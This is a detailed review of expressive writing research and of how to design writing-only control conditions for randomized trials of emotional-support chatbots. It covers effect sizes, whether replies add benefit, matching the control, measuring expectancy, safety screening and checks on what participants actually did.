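In the breakup trial described earlier, 0.15 standard deviations would be about 1.2 points on the distress questionnaire. But people in that trial who only filled in surveys improved by 3.68 points in a week. If another group had written about their breakups, they might well have improved by about 5 points and credited all of it to the writing.

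Writing about neutral topics may also help. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of expressive writing treatments*, by Gerger, Werner and colleagues, used a network meta-analysis to compare types of writing, psychotherapy and waitlists for adult survivors of trauma. According to the results that GoodTherapy quotes, people who wrote about neutral topics were doing significantly better than people on waitlists at the longest follow-up. Expressive writing beat the waitlist by 0.43, almost three times Frattaroli's average of 0.15, although the participants were different and waitlists tend to make treatments look better. Still, someone who writes about a quarrel instead of doing nothing should expect a benefit of more than 0.15.

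### Mood often worsens first

Across Smyth's studies, people who wrote about traumas became more distressed during the session than people who wrote about neutral topics, with an effect size of 0.84, larger than that of any of the later benefits. Pennebaker (1997) reports that many writers cry or are deeply upset, though most still call the writing valuable.

This distress is usually assumed to pass within an hour or two. The studies in which people got most upset did not find larger benefits later, so distress does not seem to indicate how well the writing is working. Smyth suggests that some distress may be necessary, but that more of it does not increase the benefit.

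The benefits seem to take longer to appear. Guo's 2023 meta-analysis of 31 trials, all with a follow-up and with 4,012 participants in total, found that the benefits emerged after a delay, according to Simply Psychology's *Expressive Writing for Anxiety, Depression, & Stress*. In the Korean studies, Lee and colleagues found an effect of 0.26 right after the writing programme and 0.37 at follow-up, which came within two weeks in about half of the studies. They also note that Frattaroli found larger effects in the first month than later. A trial that measured distress only as people finished writing could therefore make a useful exercise look harmful.

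People may feel low after writing and still feel better about the event they wrote about. Stapleton, Zhang and Berman (2021), in *The Event-Specific Benefits of Writing About a Difficult Life Experience*, asked 120 students to list difficult events in their lives. They randomly assigned the students to write for 20 minutes, with a break in the middle, about one of these events or about something interesting. Those who wrote about a difficult event felt stronger and less upset about it than about another event on their list, and did less to avoid thinking about it. Their fear and intrusive thoughts did not differ between the two events. Stapleton and colleagues did not expect one short session to affect general distress directly, and found only tentative signs of an indirect effect.

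### How much writing, and for whom

Most of this evidence comes from people who wrote on three to five days, whereas a chatbot user might describe a problem once. It is unclear how much that matters. Smyth found that the number and length of sessions made no difference, but that writing helped more when the sessions were spread over a longer period. Frattaroli, who included many more studies, found instead that more sessions and longer sessions helped, and that spacing did not matter. Reinhold and colleagues also found larger effects with more sessions, and with more specific topics.

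In the Korean studies, the effect of writing differed greatly with the length and structure of the sessions. Sessions of up to 15 minutes had an effect of 0.10, and longer ones had an effect of 0.35. Free writing had an effect of about 0.19, compared with 0.39 for structured writing, in which each session has its own topic and format. These figures do not account for the missing studies, so the differences between them are more informative than the figures themselves. The differences may also be misleading, because researchers who plan longer or more structured programmes may also recruit more motivated people.

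The evidence on who benefits is inconsistent. Smyth found larger effects in studies with more men. A later analysis by Reinhold and colleagues found larger effects in studies with more women, according to *Effectiveness of Expressive Writing in the Reduction of Psychological Distress* (Vukčević Marković, Bjekić and Priebe, 2020). With so few studies, either result could be chance.

It may help to write about a problem that is still going on. In Smyth's analysis, the effect on well-being was 0.99 in studies that asked people to write about a current trauma and 0.18 in studies that let them choose a past or current one. This comparison again depends on a handful of studies.

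People with severe problems may gain less. Lee and colleagues point to individual trials in which writing did not help people with severe PTSD or eating disorders, though their own analysis found similar effects in clinical and general samples. Writing can help people with physical illnesses. *The Health Benefits of Autobiographical Writing* (Valtonen, 2020) describes a trial that randomly assigned 112 patients with asthma or rheumatoid arthritis to write about either the most stressful experience of their lives or their plans for the day. Four months later, 47% of those who wrote about a stressful experience and 24% of those who wrote about their plans had improved by a clinically relevant amount.

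### When writing does not help

With an average effect this small, some trials will find that writing does nothing, and some that it makes people worse. In April 2020, Vukčević Marković and colleagues randomly assigned 120 Serbian-speaking adults to expressive writing or to whatever support they would otherwise have used. They asked the writing group to write about their lives during the COVID-19 pandemic in five 20-minute sessions over two weeks.

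One day after the last session, the writers' average stress score had risen from 10.15 to 11.56, while the control group's had fallen from 8.25 to 7.23. The groups did not differ significantly in depression, anxiety or well-being, and a month later they did not differ on any measure. Vukčević Marković and colleagues suggest that the writing may have turned into rumination, because the threat was still there and nobody knew when it would end.

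That is plausible, but the trial is weak evidence that writing is harmful. The writers were considerably more distressed from the start, and statistical adjustment may not fully correct for that. Sixteen people were missing from the main analysis. The control group did not write, so the result could be due to the pandemic as a topic, the timing of the questionnaire, or the burden of five sessions. Still, two thirds of the writers who answered a later survey said that taking part had benefited them personally. People can value an exercise that has not measurably reduced their distress, and the same could be true of a chatbot.

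A study in a Shanghai quarantine hospital in 2022 had a better result. Zheng, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of online expressive writing in reducing psychological distress*, gave patients eight days of prompts that began with their feelings and moved on to good experiences, past successes in coping, and plans for life after discharge. Mood improved in the writing group but not in the control group. However, the groups came from different zones of the hospital and were not randomized, and only 118 of the 244 patients completed the study, mostly because the others were discharged. A nurse read the writing and praised patients each day for finishing it, so they did get some response.

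### Why writing might help

Writing about a bad experience seems to help more than thinking about it. Valtonen describes an experiment by Lyubomirsky, Sousa and Dickerhoof in which 20 students wrote about their worst experience for 15 minutes on three days, 20 spent the same time thinking about theirs, and 36 did neither. Four weeks later, the thinkers were less satisfied with their lives than those who did neither. The writers were more satisfied than the thinkers, and reported better mental health and fewer physical symptoms.

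The groups were small, and the writers may have done better than the thinkers partly because thinking did harm. Even so, the experiment suggests that an inert writing control is more than a timed session of brooding. There are four main explanations of what writing adds.

**Disinhibition.** Pennebaker and Beall originally proposed that keeping an upsetting experience secret takes physical effort, which wears the body down, and that disclosing it brings relief. Their results fit this only partly. About 64% of the students who wrote only facts disclosed something personal that they had told few people, compared with 55% of those who wrote facts and feelings, yet the facts-only group's illness visits went up. Lee and colleagues considered whether writing might help Koreans more, because their culture discourages showing negative emotions, but the effect was about the same as in Western studies.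 They caution that culture is a poor measure of how much any individual holds back.

In exposure therapy, people repeatedly face a distressing memory until it upsets them less. Writing could work the same way, which would explain why longer sessions, and more of them, helped more in some analyses. In Pennebaker and Beall's 1986 experiment, the blood pressure of students who wrote about facts and feelings rose sharply after the first session and fell after later ones, as expected if writing works like exposure. But the students' mood worsened more after the later sessions, when it should have worsened less.

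Writing may help because the writer has to build a coherent account, putting events in order and connecting causes with consequences. Pennebaker and his co-workers found that people whose health improved had often used few words such as "because" and "realize" at first and many by the last day of writing. This evidence is correlational, as Smyth and colleagues point out. People who are already recovering may find it easier to explain what happened.

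**Naming feelings.** Valtonen mentions a proposal that writing eases distress by activating part of the prefrontal cortex. People usually feel worse straight after writing, which suggests that naming a feeling isn't enough to calm them. In the 1986 experiment, students who wrote only about their feelings later reported fewer kinds of illness, but their visits to the health centre rose as much as the control group's.

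Stapleton and colleagues consider exposure and disinhibition better supported than the idea that writing helps people process events. They also see good support for self-regulation, the idea that people gain confidence by finding that they can manage their emotions. These explanations are compatible, and no experiment has shown that one of them accounts for most of the benefit.

### Writing as a full treatment

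Some therapists treat PTSD mainly through writing. In written exposure therapy, patients learn about trauma and its effects and then write repeatedly about the traumatic event. *Narrative-based autobiographical memory interventions for PTSD*, a meta-analysis of 35 randomized trials, covers this therapy and several others. The 2,596 participants included refugees and survivors of war, torture and car accidents.

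The effects of such treatments can be large. *Writing therapy for posttraumatic stress* (van Emmerik and colleagues, 2013) combined trials of such therapy. Reinhold and colleagues report the result as g = 0.81, more than five times Frattaroli's average for expressive writing. In the network meta-analysis by Gerger and colleagues, enhanced forms of expressive writing beat a waitlist by 0.81, compared with 0.78 for psychotherapy.

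Part of the gap between 0.81 and 0.15 comes from using a waitlist instead of neutral-topic writing. The patients also had a specific disorder that the treatments targeted. But ordinary expressive writing had an effect of only 0.43 against the waitlist in the same network, so what the treatments added to it probably matters too. Reinhold and colleagues note that trained therapists conducted the writing treatments in van Emmerik's analysis, and suggest that writing works better for PTSD when combined with something else, such as professional feedback.

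## What a reply adds to writing

Getting a reply does not reliably make writing about a problem more helpful. In one experiment, people felt better within minutes if the reply suggested a more hopeful way to see what had happened, but a sympathetic reply worked no better than no reply. In another, people who were guided by therapists while they wrote seem to have benefited less than people who wrote alone.

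Researchers have seldom tested replies, because the usual method leaves them out. *Opening Up by Writing It Down* (2016) recounts that Pennebaker considered having people talk about their traumas in a laboratory, but found it "too complicated" to decide who should listen and how they should react. In his 1997 review, he noted that only a few studies had used talking, and that writers generally got no feedback.

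### Five ways a reply could help

Before a chatbot trial starts, the researchers should state how they expect the replies to help, because different explanations predict different results.

| How replies might help | What the trial should find if they do |
|---|---|
| Asking deeper questions | Chatbot users write more about the hardest parts of the problem than people on a blank page do. They may feel worse straight afterwards and better weeks later. |
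| Suggesting a new interpretation | Users change their minds about what the event means and feel less upset about it. People who already see it differently gain little. |
| Validating feelings | Users feel calmer straight away but think about the event much as before. |
| Giving advice | Little changes until users act on the advice. It helps most with problems they can do something about. |
| Making people feel heard | Users feel less lonely and better supported, perhaps depending on who they think is replying. |

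Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, and the chatbot suggests that the sister was frightened, not spiteful. Asking the woman a week later why she thinks her sister said what she did would test the chatbot's method more directly than a general depression questionnaire would.

Some of these benefits may not require a reply. A structured writing exercise can include a searching question or a prompt to consider the quarrel from the sister's side, though it is unlikely to make anyone feel heard.

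### Sympathy or a new interpretation

*An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* (Batenburg and Das, 2014) compared two kinds of reply with no reply. Its 115 participants, mostly students, wrote for 15 minutes about the most stressful event currently affecting them. Half explored their deepest emotions, while the other half wrote about the event's good and bad consequences, the opportunities it offered and how they were coping.

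Some participants then got a short message, written in advance by the researchers, that appeared to come from another participant. The sympathetic version mentioned a similar experience and said "I understand how it must have felt". The reframing version praised how the recipient had dealt with the situation and said that the experience would make similar ones easier to handle. The table gives average scores, on scales from 1 to 5, for people who had written about their emotions.

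| Reply | Negative emotions | Physical symptoms, such as headache |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.19 | 1.69 |
| Sympathetic | 2.35 | 1.86 |
| Reframing | 1.64 | 1.30 |

Negative emotions were 0.55 points lower after the reframing message than after no reply. That is an effect size of about 0.75, close to the conventional threshold for a large effect. But with roughly 18 people in each group, the true effect size could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.4. The difference in symptoms was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

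The sympathetic message did not differ significantly from no reply on either measure. Participants still found it more soothing and comforting than the reframing message, and rated the two equally supportive overall. Their ratings of a message were almost uncorrelated with how they felt afterwards (r = 0.09). A chatbot's satisfaction ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether its replies reduce distress.

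The replies made no significant difference to participants who had written about consequences and opportunities. Their negative emotions averaged 1.77, nearly as low as the 1.64 among participants who wrote about their emotions and got the reframing message. So the writing instructions may have done much of what the reframing message did, and a chatbot might not help much more than a structured writing exercise.

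The benefits of better instructions may also last longer than a few minutes. In another experiment, researchers encouraged some writers to accept their emotions and explore them openly. Two weeks later, these writers were less depressed than people who had done ordinary expressive writing or written about how they used their time. This difference appeared only among people who wrote longer essays. The researchers didn't randomly assign essay length, so the people who wrote more may simply have been more motivated.

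Batenburg and Das measured emotions just after the writing, so the reframing message may only have shortened the usual temporary dip in mood. The message also included praise, which could have cheered people up without changing how they saw the event. The researchers didn't tell the no-reply group that someone would read their story and respond, so comparisons with that group include the effect of expecting a reader. That effect can't explain why reframing did better than sympathy.

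Neither message referred to anything the participant had written. If the reframing message helped, a reply can help without showing any understanding of the person's problem. This is a good reason to include a scripted bot in a chatbot trial.

### When therapists guided the writing

Researchers at Wayne State University tested whether therapists could improve expressive writing by guiding it. They recruited 163 students who were still bothered by a stressful experience and randomly assigned them to four groups. All of them wrote on a computer in three 30-minute sessions over about a week.

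One group wrote about managing their time, and another did expressive writing with no feedback. In a third group, a therapist gave each student individual guidance before sessions. In the fourth, the therapist sent guidance by instant message while the student was writing. This is about as close as an experiment with a human replying has come to a chatbot conversation.

The researchers expected instant messages to help most, but six weeks later the students who had received them were doing worse than the other groups on several measures. Students guided in advance were doing worse on some. Guidance worked relatively poorly for students who were less agreeable, less extraverted or more conscientious. The researchers concluded that guidance, especially in real time, "may interfere with emotional processing".

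The students' writing suggests a possible reason. Those who received instant messages wrote less than the other students who described a stressful experience, and the sessions stirred up less emotion in them. This resembles the earlier invented example in which replies cut the writing short. Replies also take time to read. At an ordinary pace, reading ten 100-word replies from a chatbot would take about four minutes of a 20-minute session.

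The evidence of harm is weaker than the published conclusion suggests. An earlier dissertation, which appears to describe the same experiment, found that the four groups did about equally well. Symptoms fell in all of them, including the group that wrote about managing their time, a topic that may itself help a stressed student. However, both accounts report that guidance did not produce the expected benefit.

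At the start, students found all four activities equally credible. By the end, they found the guided versions most credible, although these had not worked better.

### A chatbot that asks for long answers

A chatbot may interrupt less if it asks for long answers. *Expressive Interviewing Agents to Support Health-Related Behavior Change* (Stewart, 2023) reports a trial of a system that does this, called Expressive Interviewing. The system combines expressive writing with motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws on people's own reasons for changing. It follows fixed rules and does not use a language model.

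The system asked people about the main issues in their lives during the COVID-19 pandemic, what they were looking forward to, what advice they would give others, and what they were grateful for. It also looked for topics and emotions in their answers. It might ask someone who wrote about work, "How has work changed under COVID?", or tell someone who seemed sad, "There is sadness in your writing". People wrote roughly 53 words per response and spent an average of 15 minutes on the interview.

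In 2021, the researchers randomly assigned people from Prolific to the interview or to a control group that only filled in surveys. Each group had 100 people, and 88 finished in the interview group and 63 in the control group. Among those who did the interview, average stress fell from 3.41 to 2.58 on a 7-point scale by the end of the session.

That fall is a before-and-after change, because nobody asked the control group about stress at those times. It is still notable, because mood usually dips after expressive writing. Stress may have fallen because three of the four main questions were about something hopeful or constructive. People may also have felt relieved to have finished a task they were paid for only if they spent at least 15 minutes on it.

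Two weeks later, the change in mental health did not differ between the two groups. Stewart reports a slight difference in social activity (p = 0.03), but this compares each group's average across surveys taken before and after the interview. Social activity did not change significantly more in one group than in the other (p = 0.84), so the slight difference is not good evidence that the interview had an effect. The uneven dropout could also have made the groups less comparable.

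The trial can't show whether the follow-up questions and comments helped, because the control group did no writing. A better test would give another group the four main questions on a page, with the same minimum time.

### Having a reader or a listener

People may benefit from having an audience even if it never replies. In two experiments, 65 and 48 students wrote personal stories under their own names and learned only afterwards whether their classmates would read them. In the following weeks, psychological symptoms fell more among students who expected classmates to read their stories than among those whose stories stayed private.

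The students learned this after they had finished writing, so an audience could not have changed what they wrote. In the second experiment, the benefit appeared to come from a drop in anxiety and other negative feelings about what they had disclosed. Perhaps they had feared exposure and found that they could bear it. If so, a chatbot may not have the same effect, because telling it a secret is less frightening than telling a class.

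Olga Slavin-Spenny and colleagues compared several ways of disclosing a stressful experience, including writing about it and talking to a facilitator (summarised in Mental Health Update, 2010). A live listener did not clearly add to the benefit. After six weeks, stress had fallen about as much in the control group as in the disclosure groups.

People who had written or talked about their experiences did report more post-traumatic growth, which includes finding meaning in what happened and appreciating life more. Whether they wrote or talked made no difference. This suggests that putting an experience into words, with or without a listener, can change how people see it without reducing their stress.

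### Does it matter who replies?

If replies help by making people feel heard, they might help less when people know a machine wrote them. *Emotional support through AI* (Hu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 279 people who vented about their feelings. Everyone received similar replies from an AI chatbot, and half knew this. The researchers led the others to think a person was replying, and edited the replies slightly to make this believable.

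Stress and loneliness fell and perceived social support rose by similar amounts in both groups. An experiment of this size could easily miss a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, but a large advantage for the supposed human is unlikely. The experiment had no group that vented without getting replies, so the improvements could have come from venting alone.

The results for loneliness and support differ from those of an earlier study by Hu, in which venting to AI did not significantly improve either, according to Hu's university, SMU in Singapore. The university suggests that people may have felt less connected because they knew the listener was artificial. That explanation fits poorly with the 2026 experiment, in which people who knew they were talking to AI improved as much as those who thought they were talking to a person.

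People may even prefer a machine when they fear being judged. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) asked 600 people to imagine that they worked in a bookshop and had arrived late. They listened to a recording of a rude supervisor, wrote about how it made them feel, and then all heard the same supportive message. Half believed it came from a co-worker and half from an AI system.

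People who believed the message came from AI felt less anxious (d = 0.57) and less stressed (d = 0.37) than those who believed it came from a human, and worried less about what the supporter thought of them. A larger experiment with 1,099 people found smaller differences in the same direction, whether the supposed human was a co-worker or a stranger on a helpline. Both experiments took place in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot like today's, and participants only imagined the rude supervisor.

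Raveendhran and Foulk also had 448 people describe a real bad encounter and get one reply, either from another participant or from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model now several generations old. Again, people worried less about being judged by AI. But negative feelings, anxiety and stress did not differ significantly between the groups, and both groups expressed about the same amount of negative emotion in what they wrote.

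The label can have the opposite effect on feeling heard. Raveendhran and Foulk describe research by Yin and colleagues in which AI-written responses made people feel more heard than human-written ones. But people felt less heard when they learned that a response came from AI, even if the words were identical. A trial that measured only this feeling could therefore lead to a different conclusion from one that measured anxiety.

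### From human replies to language models

Of the five explanations, the best supported is that a reply adds a new interpretation, but the evidence is one small experiment that measured emotions and symptoms within minutes. Students who expected classmates to read their stories had fewer symptoms weeks later, but they benefited from having readers, not from anything the readers said. The evidence that deeper questions help is weaker, because guidance from therapists did not help and Expressive Interviewing was not compared with a writing group.

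Advice is harder to judge. Research on supportive messages, which Batenburg and Das review, has found that people consider advice helpful in some situations but not in others. In much of that research, people rated messages in imaginary situations. Such ratings can't show whether someone who follows the advice ends up less distressed than someone who writes about the problem and works out what to do alone.

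The results for reframing could plausibly carry over to language models, because participants only read a short text on a screen, and a model could write the same text. However, participants thought the text came from someone who had read their story, and "I admire the way you dealt with this situation" may mean less from a chatbot. A model can also fit a new interpretation to the details of a quarrel, which could make the interpretation more convincing, or wrong if the user has left out important facts.

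A chatbot that mostly agrees with its users gives them something closer to the sympathetic message, which people liked but which did not improve their mood. Researchers should record how often the chatbot offers a new interpretation. If it rarely does, finding no added effect would be weak evidence about whether reframing works.

It is less clear how the results on guidance apply to chatbots. A model answers within seconds, so its users wait less than the students who wrote to a therapist, but they still have to stop and read. Timing may matter, because the reframing message arrived after people had finished writing, while the least successful guidance arrived as they wrote. It can't be the whole explanation, because guidance before sessions did not help either. Researchers could test timing by randomly assigning chatbot users either to have a conversation or to write for 15 minutes without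 interruption and then get a single reply.

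## Designing the writing control

A writing control should match the chatbot session in everything except the replies. *Recommendations for the development, implementation, and reporting of control interventions* (Hohenschurz-Schmidt, Vase and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that a control should copy as much of the treatment as possible, apart from the part the trial is testing. The control also has to be inert, but only with respect to the mechanism under study, which here is the replies.

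*A multimodal manual therapy, exercise, and psychological intervention for painful diabetic neuropathy* describes a trial whose control closely matched the treatment. The same staff delivered both, with the same number and length of sessions, the same equipment and similar topics of conversation. The control group had a general discussion of their pain in place of the treatment's techniques from a form of psychotherapy. A writing page is easier to match because no staff deliver it, but researchers still have to make several decisions, starting with the prompt.

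### The opening prompt

Both groups should get the same opening prompt, word for word. Participants should choose their problem before random assignment, because someone who knows they won't get a reply might pick a more private problem than someone about to use a chatbot.

Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, compared participants who discussed topics such as guilt with a chatbot and participants who wrote journal entries from the same prompts. To check whether the two groups started alike, they compared the first messages to the chatbot with the journal entries. The messages averaged 13 words and the entries 12, with no difference in emotional tone, so the groups were doing much the same thing until the chatbot first replied. In a trial with longer writing, researchers could compare the chatbot users' first messages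 with each writer's first few lines.

The prompt should ask about the problem without suggesting how to feel better about it. Hoult and colleagues found that, of the positive topics they reviewed, writing about gratitude or one's best possible future had the most consistent benefits. A prompt that ends by asking what the writer is grateful for would therefore add a second treatment.

### Time, screen and privacy

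Both groups should spend the same number of minutes on the task, over the same number of sessions. Their word counts will probably differ. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), people wrote an average of 284 words to a chatbot in 23 minutes, or about 12 words a minute, because they also had to read and wait. Someone writing without interruption could easily produce twice as much. Researchers should not try to match word counts, since how much people write depends partly on the chatbot's replies.

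The writing page should open on the same kind of device as the chatbot, in the same app, with the same colours and text box. Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* that notifications may also need matching. Both groups should receive the same payment and reminders. If only the chatbot group gets a cheerful message every evening, the trial also tests the effect of that message.

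People write differently when they expect a reader, and earlier experiments suggest that having readers can reduce symptoms. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial that compared a companion chatbot with word games. The researchers waited until the end to ask for permission to collect the conversations, because knowing that someone would read them might have changed how people used the chatbot. Asking at the end protects natural behaviour, but some people will refuse, perhaps more in one group than in the other. Whenever researchers ask, both groups should get the same information about who can see their text and how long it will be stored.

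### A believable reason to write

People who think they have been given a dummy task may not try hard. The length, detail and wording of an explanation affect how credible a treatment seems, according to research cited in *Psychometric properties of the credibility/expectancy questionnaire* (Devilly and Borkovec, 2000). The explanations for the two groups should therefore be about equally long and equally confident, and both should be true. The writing group could be told that "many people find that writing a problem out helps them see it more clearly", which is honest and gives them a reason to begin.

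An advertisement that says "Try two ways of working through a problem" will attract people willing to do either activity. Hohenschurz-Schmidt and colleagues advise against the words "sham" and "placebo", which suggest deceit or a treatment with no benefit of its own. They prefer telling participants that the control is the same as the treatment with one component removed.

### Three kinds of page

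The simplest control is a blank page under the opening prompt. But chatbots also ask questions, which may help people say more. *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (2026), which describes a system for recording emotions, proposes that follow-up questions in a conversation help people clarify feelings that are hard to put into words. Researchers can test this hypothesis by adding questions to the page.

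A writing control can show everyone the same few questions at fixed times, such as "What happened next?" after five minutes and "What else is bothering you about this?" after ten. These questions appear whatever the person has written, so they are not replies.

Another option is a yoked page, which shows each writer the questions that a chatbot put to some other user, in the same order and after the same number of minutes. Writers get the kind of questions a chatbot asks, but these were asked in response to someone else's story.

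Suppose average distress falls by 8 points in the chatbot group. The table shows invented results for each of the three pages and what the added effect would still include.

| Control | Fall in distress | Added effect | What the added effect still includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 6 | 2 | Everything in the replies, including being asked to go on |
| Preset questions | 6.5 | 1.5 | The chatbot's own choice of questions, their fit to the story, comfort, advice and feeling heard |
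| Yoked page | 7 | 1 | The fit of the questions to the story, comfort, advice and feeling heard |

In this example, being asked to go on accounts for half a point of the benefit, and the chatbot's choice of questions accounts for another half. The last point depends on getting replies to one's own story. As before, this division assumes that the parts add together.

A yoked page, which reuses the questions a chatbot asked someone else, is hard to build well. A man who has written about his boss can't answer "Have you told your sister how you feel?", so researchers would have to change it to "Have you told the other person how you feel?" and match people with similar problems. Even then, some questions won't fit what the person has written. If those questions irritate people, the chatbot will look better than it is. Researchers also need consent to reuse questions from someone's conversation,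 and must remove anything that could identify that person. Collecting the questions in a pilot study is simplest, because the first writers in the main trial then don't have to wait for chatbot users to finish.

The blank page is the best default because it is closest to what people could do without a chatbot and is easy for other researchers to reproduce. A further group with preset questions or a yoked page is worth adding when researchers want to know why the chatbot's replies help.

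### Controls that are too thin or too strong

A writing control is too weak if its participants spend less time or effort on the problem than the chatbot group. In the study by Heffner and colleagues, chatbot users had three conversations of about five minutes each, while journal writers spent about a minute on each of twelve topics. The total times were similar, but chatbot users spent about five times as long on each topic before rating their happiness.

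Writing twelve words about feeling depressed may be just enough to bring the feeling back, and a person who then rates their happiness has had no time to work through it. The chatbot's advantage in that study could therefore come from its replies, the extra time, or both.

The opposite mistake is to give the writing group a therapeutic technique. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) compared a relationship chatbot with a series of short writing tasks. Participants first summarised a recent disagreement with their partner, then wrote about it from the perspective of a neutral third party who wanted the best for everyone. The researchers chose this exercise because it closely matched the chatbot session in length and mental effort, but earlier research had found that it improved relationships.

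The chatbot group and the control group, which did a structured writing exercise, did about equally well on most measures. Because the exercise is a rival treatment, this result is useful to someone choosing between it and the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether replies add anything to ordinary writing.

Researchers can check the page for questions that a therapist would use to change how a client sees the problem, and remove them. They could keep "What happened next?" but would remove "What would you say to a friend in your position?" because it invites people to judge themselves more kindly.

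### Safety in both groups

Safety screening should happen before random assignment and apply the same rules to everyone. Vowels and colleagues excluded people who reported recent thoughts of self-harm, violence from a partner or frequent emotional abuse. They sent links to support services to people excluded for elevated risk. At the end, participants in both groups got details of online counselling.

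Keeping participants safe during the session is harder. A chatbot may respond to a mention of suicide with a helpline number, while a blank page does nothing. Researchers also can't rely on the chatbot, since Vowels and colleagues found that theirs did not consistently identify possible safety concerns. Both screens should always show a link to help. Any software that scans for signs of danger should scan both groups' text, and staff should follow the same steps when it finds something. Otherwise the chatbot group might get more human attention, or the writing group might be at greater risk.

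Hoult and colleagues mention that some researchers have cautioned against having people write about traumatic experiences alone at home, because the writing often brings on negative emotions. A trial about everyday problems can reduce this risk by asking people not to choose their worst trauma. Researchers should also tell both groups beforehand that they may feel worse for a while and can stop at any time without losing their payment.

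### Measuring what people expect

Participants can't be blinded, meaning kept from knowing which group they are in, because they can see whether anything replies. Researchers can still avoid revealing which activity they expect to work better, and can have someone who doesn't know which group is which analyse the results. But the groups may differ in how much they expect to benefit, so the trial has to measure those expectations.

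The usual tool is the Credibility/Expectancy Questionnaire. It has six questions, shown here with wording adapted to a trial about a personal problem.

| Question | Scale | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| How logical does this activity seem? | 1 to 9 | Credibility |
| How successful do you think it will be in making you less upset? | 1 to 9 | Credibility |
| How confident would you be in recommending it to a friend with a similar problem? | 1 to 9 | Credibility |
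| How much improvement do you think will occur? | 0 to 100% | Expectancy |
| How much do you really feel it will help? | 1 to 9 | Expectancy |
| How much improvement do you really feel will occur? | 0 to 100% | Expectancy |

Rewording the questions is normal. *USleep*, a trial of audio recordings for poor sleepers, asked about recommending "this app feature" instead of a treatment. Devilly and Borkovec found that the questions measure two related things, credibility (how convincing an activity seems) and expectancy. Answers were fairly stable over a week, with correlations of 0.75 for credibility and 0.82 for expectancy.

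Because the questions use different scales, researchers standardize each answer by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. They then add up the three answers for credibility and the three for expectancy. Researchers must calculate the average and standard deviation across both groups combined, because standardizing within each group would give both an average of zero and hide any difference between them.

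People should answer questions about their expectations after reading about their assigned activity but before starting it. Hohenschurz-Schmidt and colleagues recommend measuring expectations again once participants have started. The later answers are harder to interpret because people may expect more from an activity that is already helping.

#### When one group expects more

The best time to deal with unequal expectancy is before the trial. Researchers can show each explanation to a different group of 100 people and have them answer the six questions. If people expect much less from writing, the researchers can rewrite the explanations and test them again. Groups of this size let them estimate the gap in expectancy to within about 0.28 standard deviations.

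Some gap in expectancy will probably remain, but researchers can estimate how much it could matter. The synthesis of 81 samples mentioned earlier found a correlation of 0.18 between patients' expectations and their improvement. Suppose chatbot users' expectancy is half a standard deviation higher than the writers'. If the whole correlation were causal, the gap would produce a difference in outcome of about 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 standard deviations. That is more than half of an added effect of 0.15, but less than a fifth of an added effect of 0.5.

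This is a rough guide, since the correlation may be higher or lower in a chatbot trial. Statistically adjusting the result for expectancy is no more certain, because expectancy is measured after assignment and people with high expectations may differ in other ways that affect their outcomes. An adjusted analysis can be a useful addition, but it shouldn't replace the original comparison.

A small trial described by Devilly and Borkovec shows how such an analysis can mislead. It compared two treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder, with 11 people in each group. One treatment raised much higher expectations and also worked better. Across all 22 people, expectancy was strongly correlated with improvement on several measures, but within the group that got the other treatment, it was not significantly correlated with improvement on any. Some of the overall correlation may have arisen because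 the more effective treatment also raised higher expectations.

### Participants who wanted the chatbot

People also differ in which activity they would choose. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI chatbot or another participant. They then randomly assigned people to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice. They analyzed these conversations for 944 people in two experiments, one using ChatGPT and the other Claude.

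Among people who had chosen AI, those who got it rated empathy 0.72 points higher and satisfaction 1.22 points higher than those who got a human. Among people who had chosen a human, AI had no significant advantage in empathy, enjoyment or desire to continue. Those who got AI were still 0.52 points more satisfied, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result.

When Shi and colleagues had a language model rate the conversations, the AI's messages were equally empathic whether or not people had wanted AI. The difference apparently arose because preference changed how people experienced similar replies.

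These ratings don't show whether people became less distressed, and no group wrote without getting a reply. The random assignment was also imperfect, because people who waited three minutes without getting a human partner were switched to AI. Still, if a trial with a writing control found a similar pattern, the added effect would depend on who signed up.

Suppose a chatbot reduces distress by 3 points more than writing does among people who want a chatbot, and the two work equally well for everyone else. The chatbot's average advantage would be 2.7 points in a trial where 90% of participants want a chatbot, but 1.5 points in a trial where half do. Random assignment makes both comparisons fair, but neither result would apply to a population with a different mix of preferences.

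Before assigning participants, researchers should ask whether they would prefer the chatbot or the writing activity, then randomize separately within each preference group and report the chatbot's added effect over writing for each. If the effect is larger among people who preferred the chatbot, the preference itself may not be the reason, because those people may also be younger or more used to AI.

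Asking participants after the trial whether they prefer to talk to AI or a human is too late, because the conversations can change their preference. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, 70% of people who had just talked to AI chose AI for next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. Among 981 people who talked to ChatGPT daily for 28 days, the share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25% to 32%.

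### Checking what people did

A well-designed page is no use if people leave it open while they make dinner. Researchers should record at least four things:

- **Words written.** The count should leave out the chatbot's replies and any text pasted from elsewhere. Averages can hide a lot: in *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, the standard deviation was 243 words, nearly as large as the average of 284.
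- **Time on task.** Software can record typing, scrolling and long pauses. A pause is not always idleness, since people may stop to think, and chatbot users have to read.
- **Share of text about the problem.** Two people can independently mark each sentence as being about the problem or not, without being told which group it came from. Someone who fills the page with weekend plans has done neutral-topic writing.
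- **Use of outside chatbots.** Both groups should say at the end of the trial whether they discussed the problem with another chatbot, and how often. The question should make clear that an honest answer won't affect their payment.

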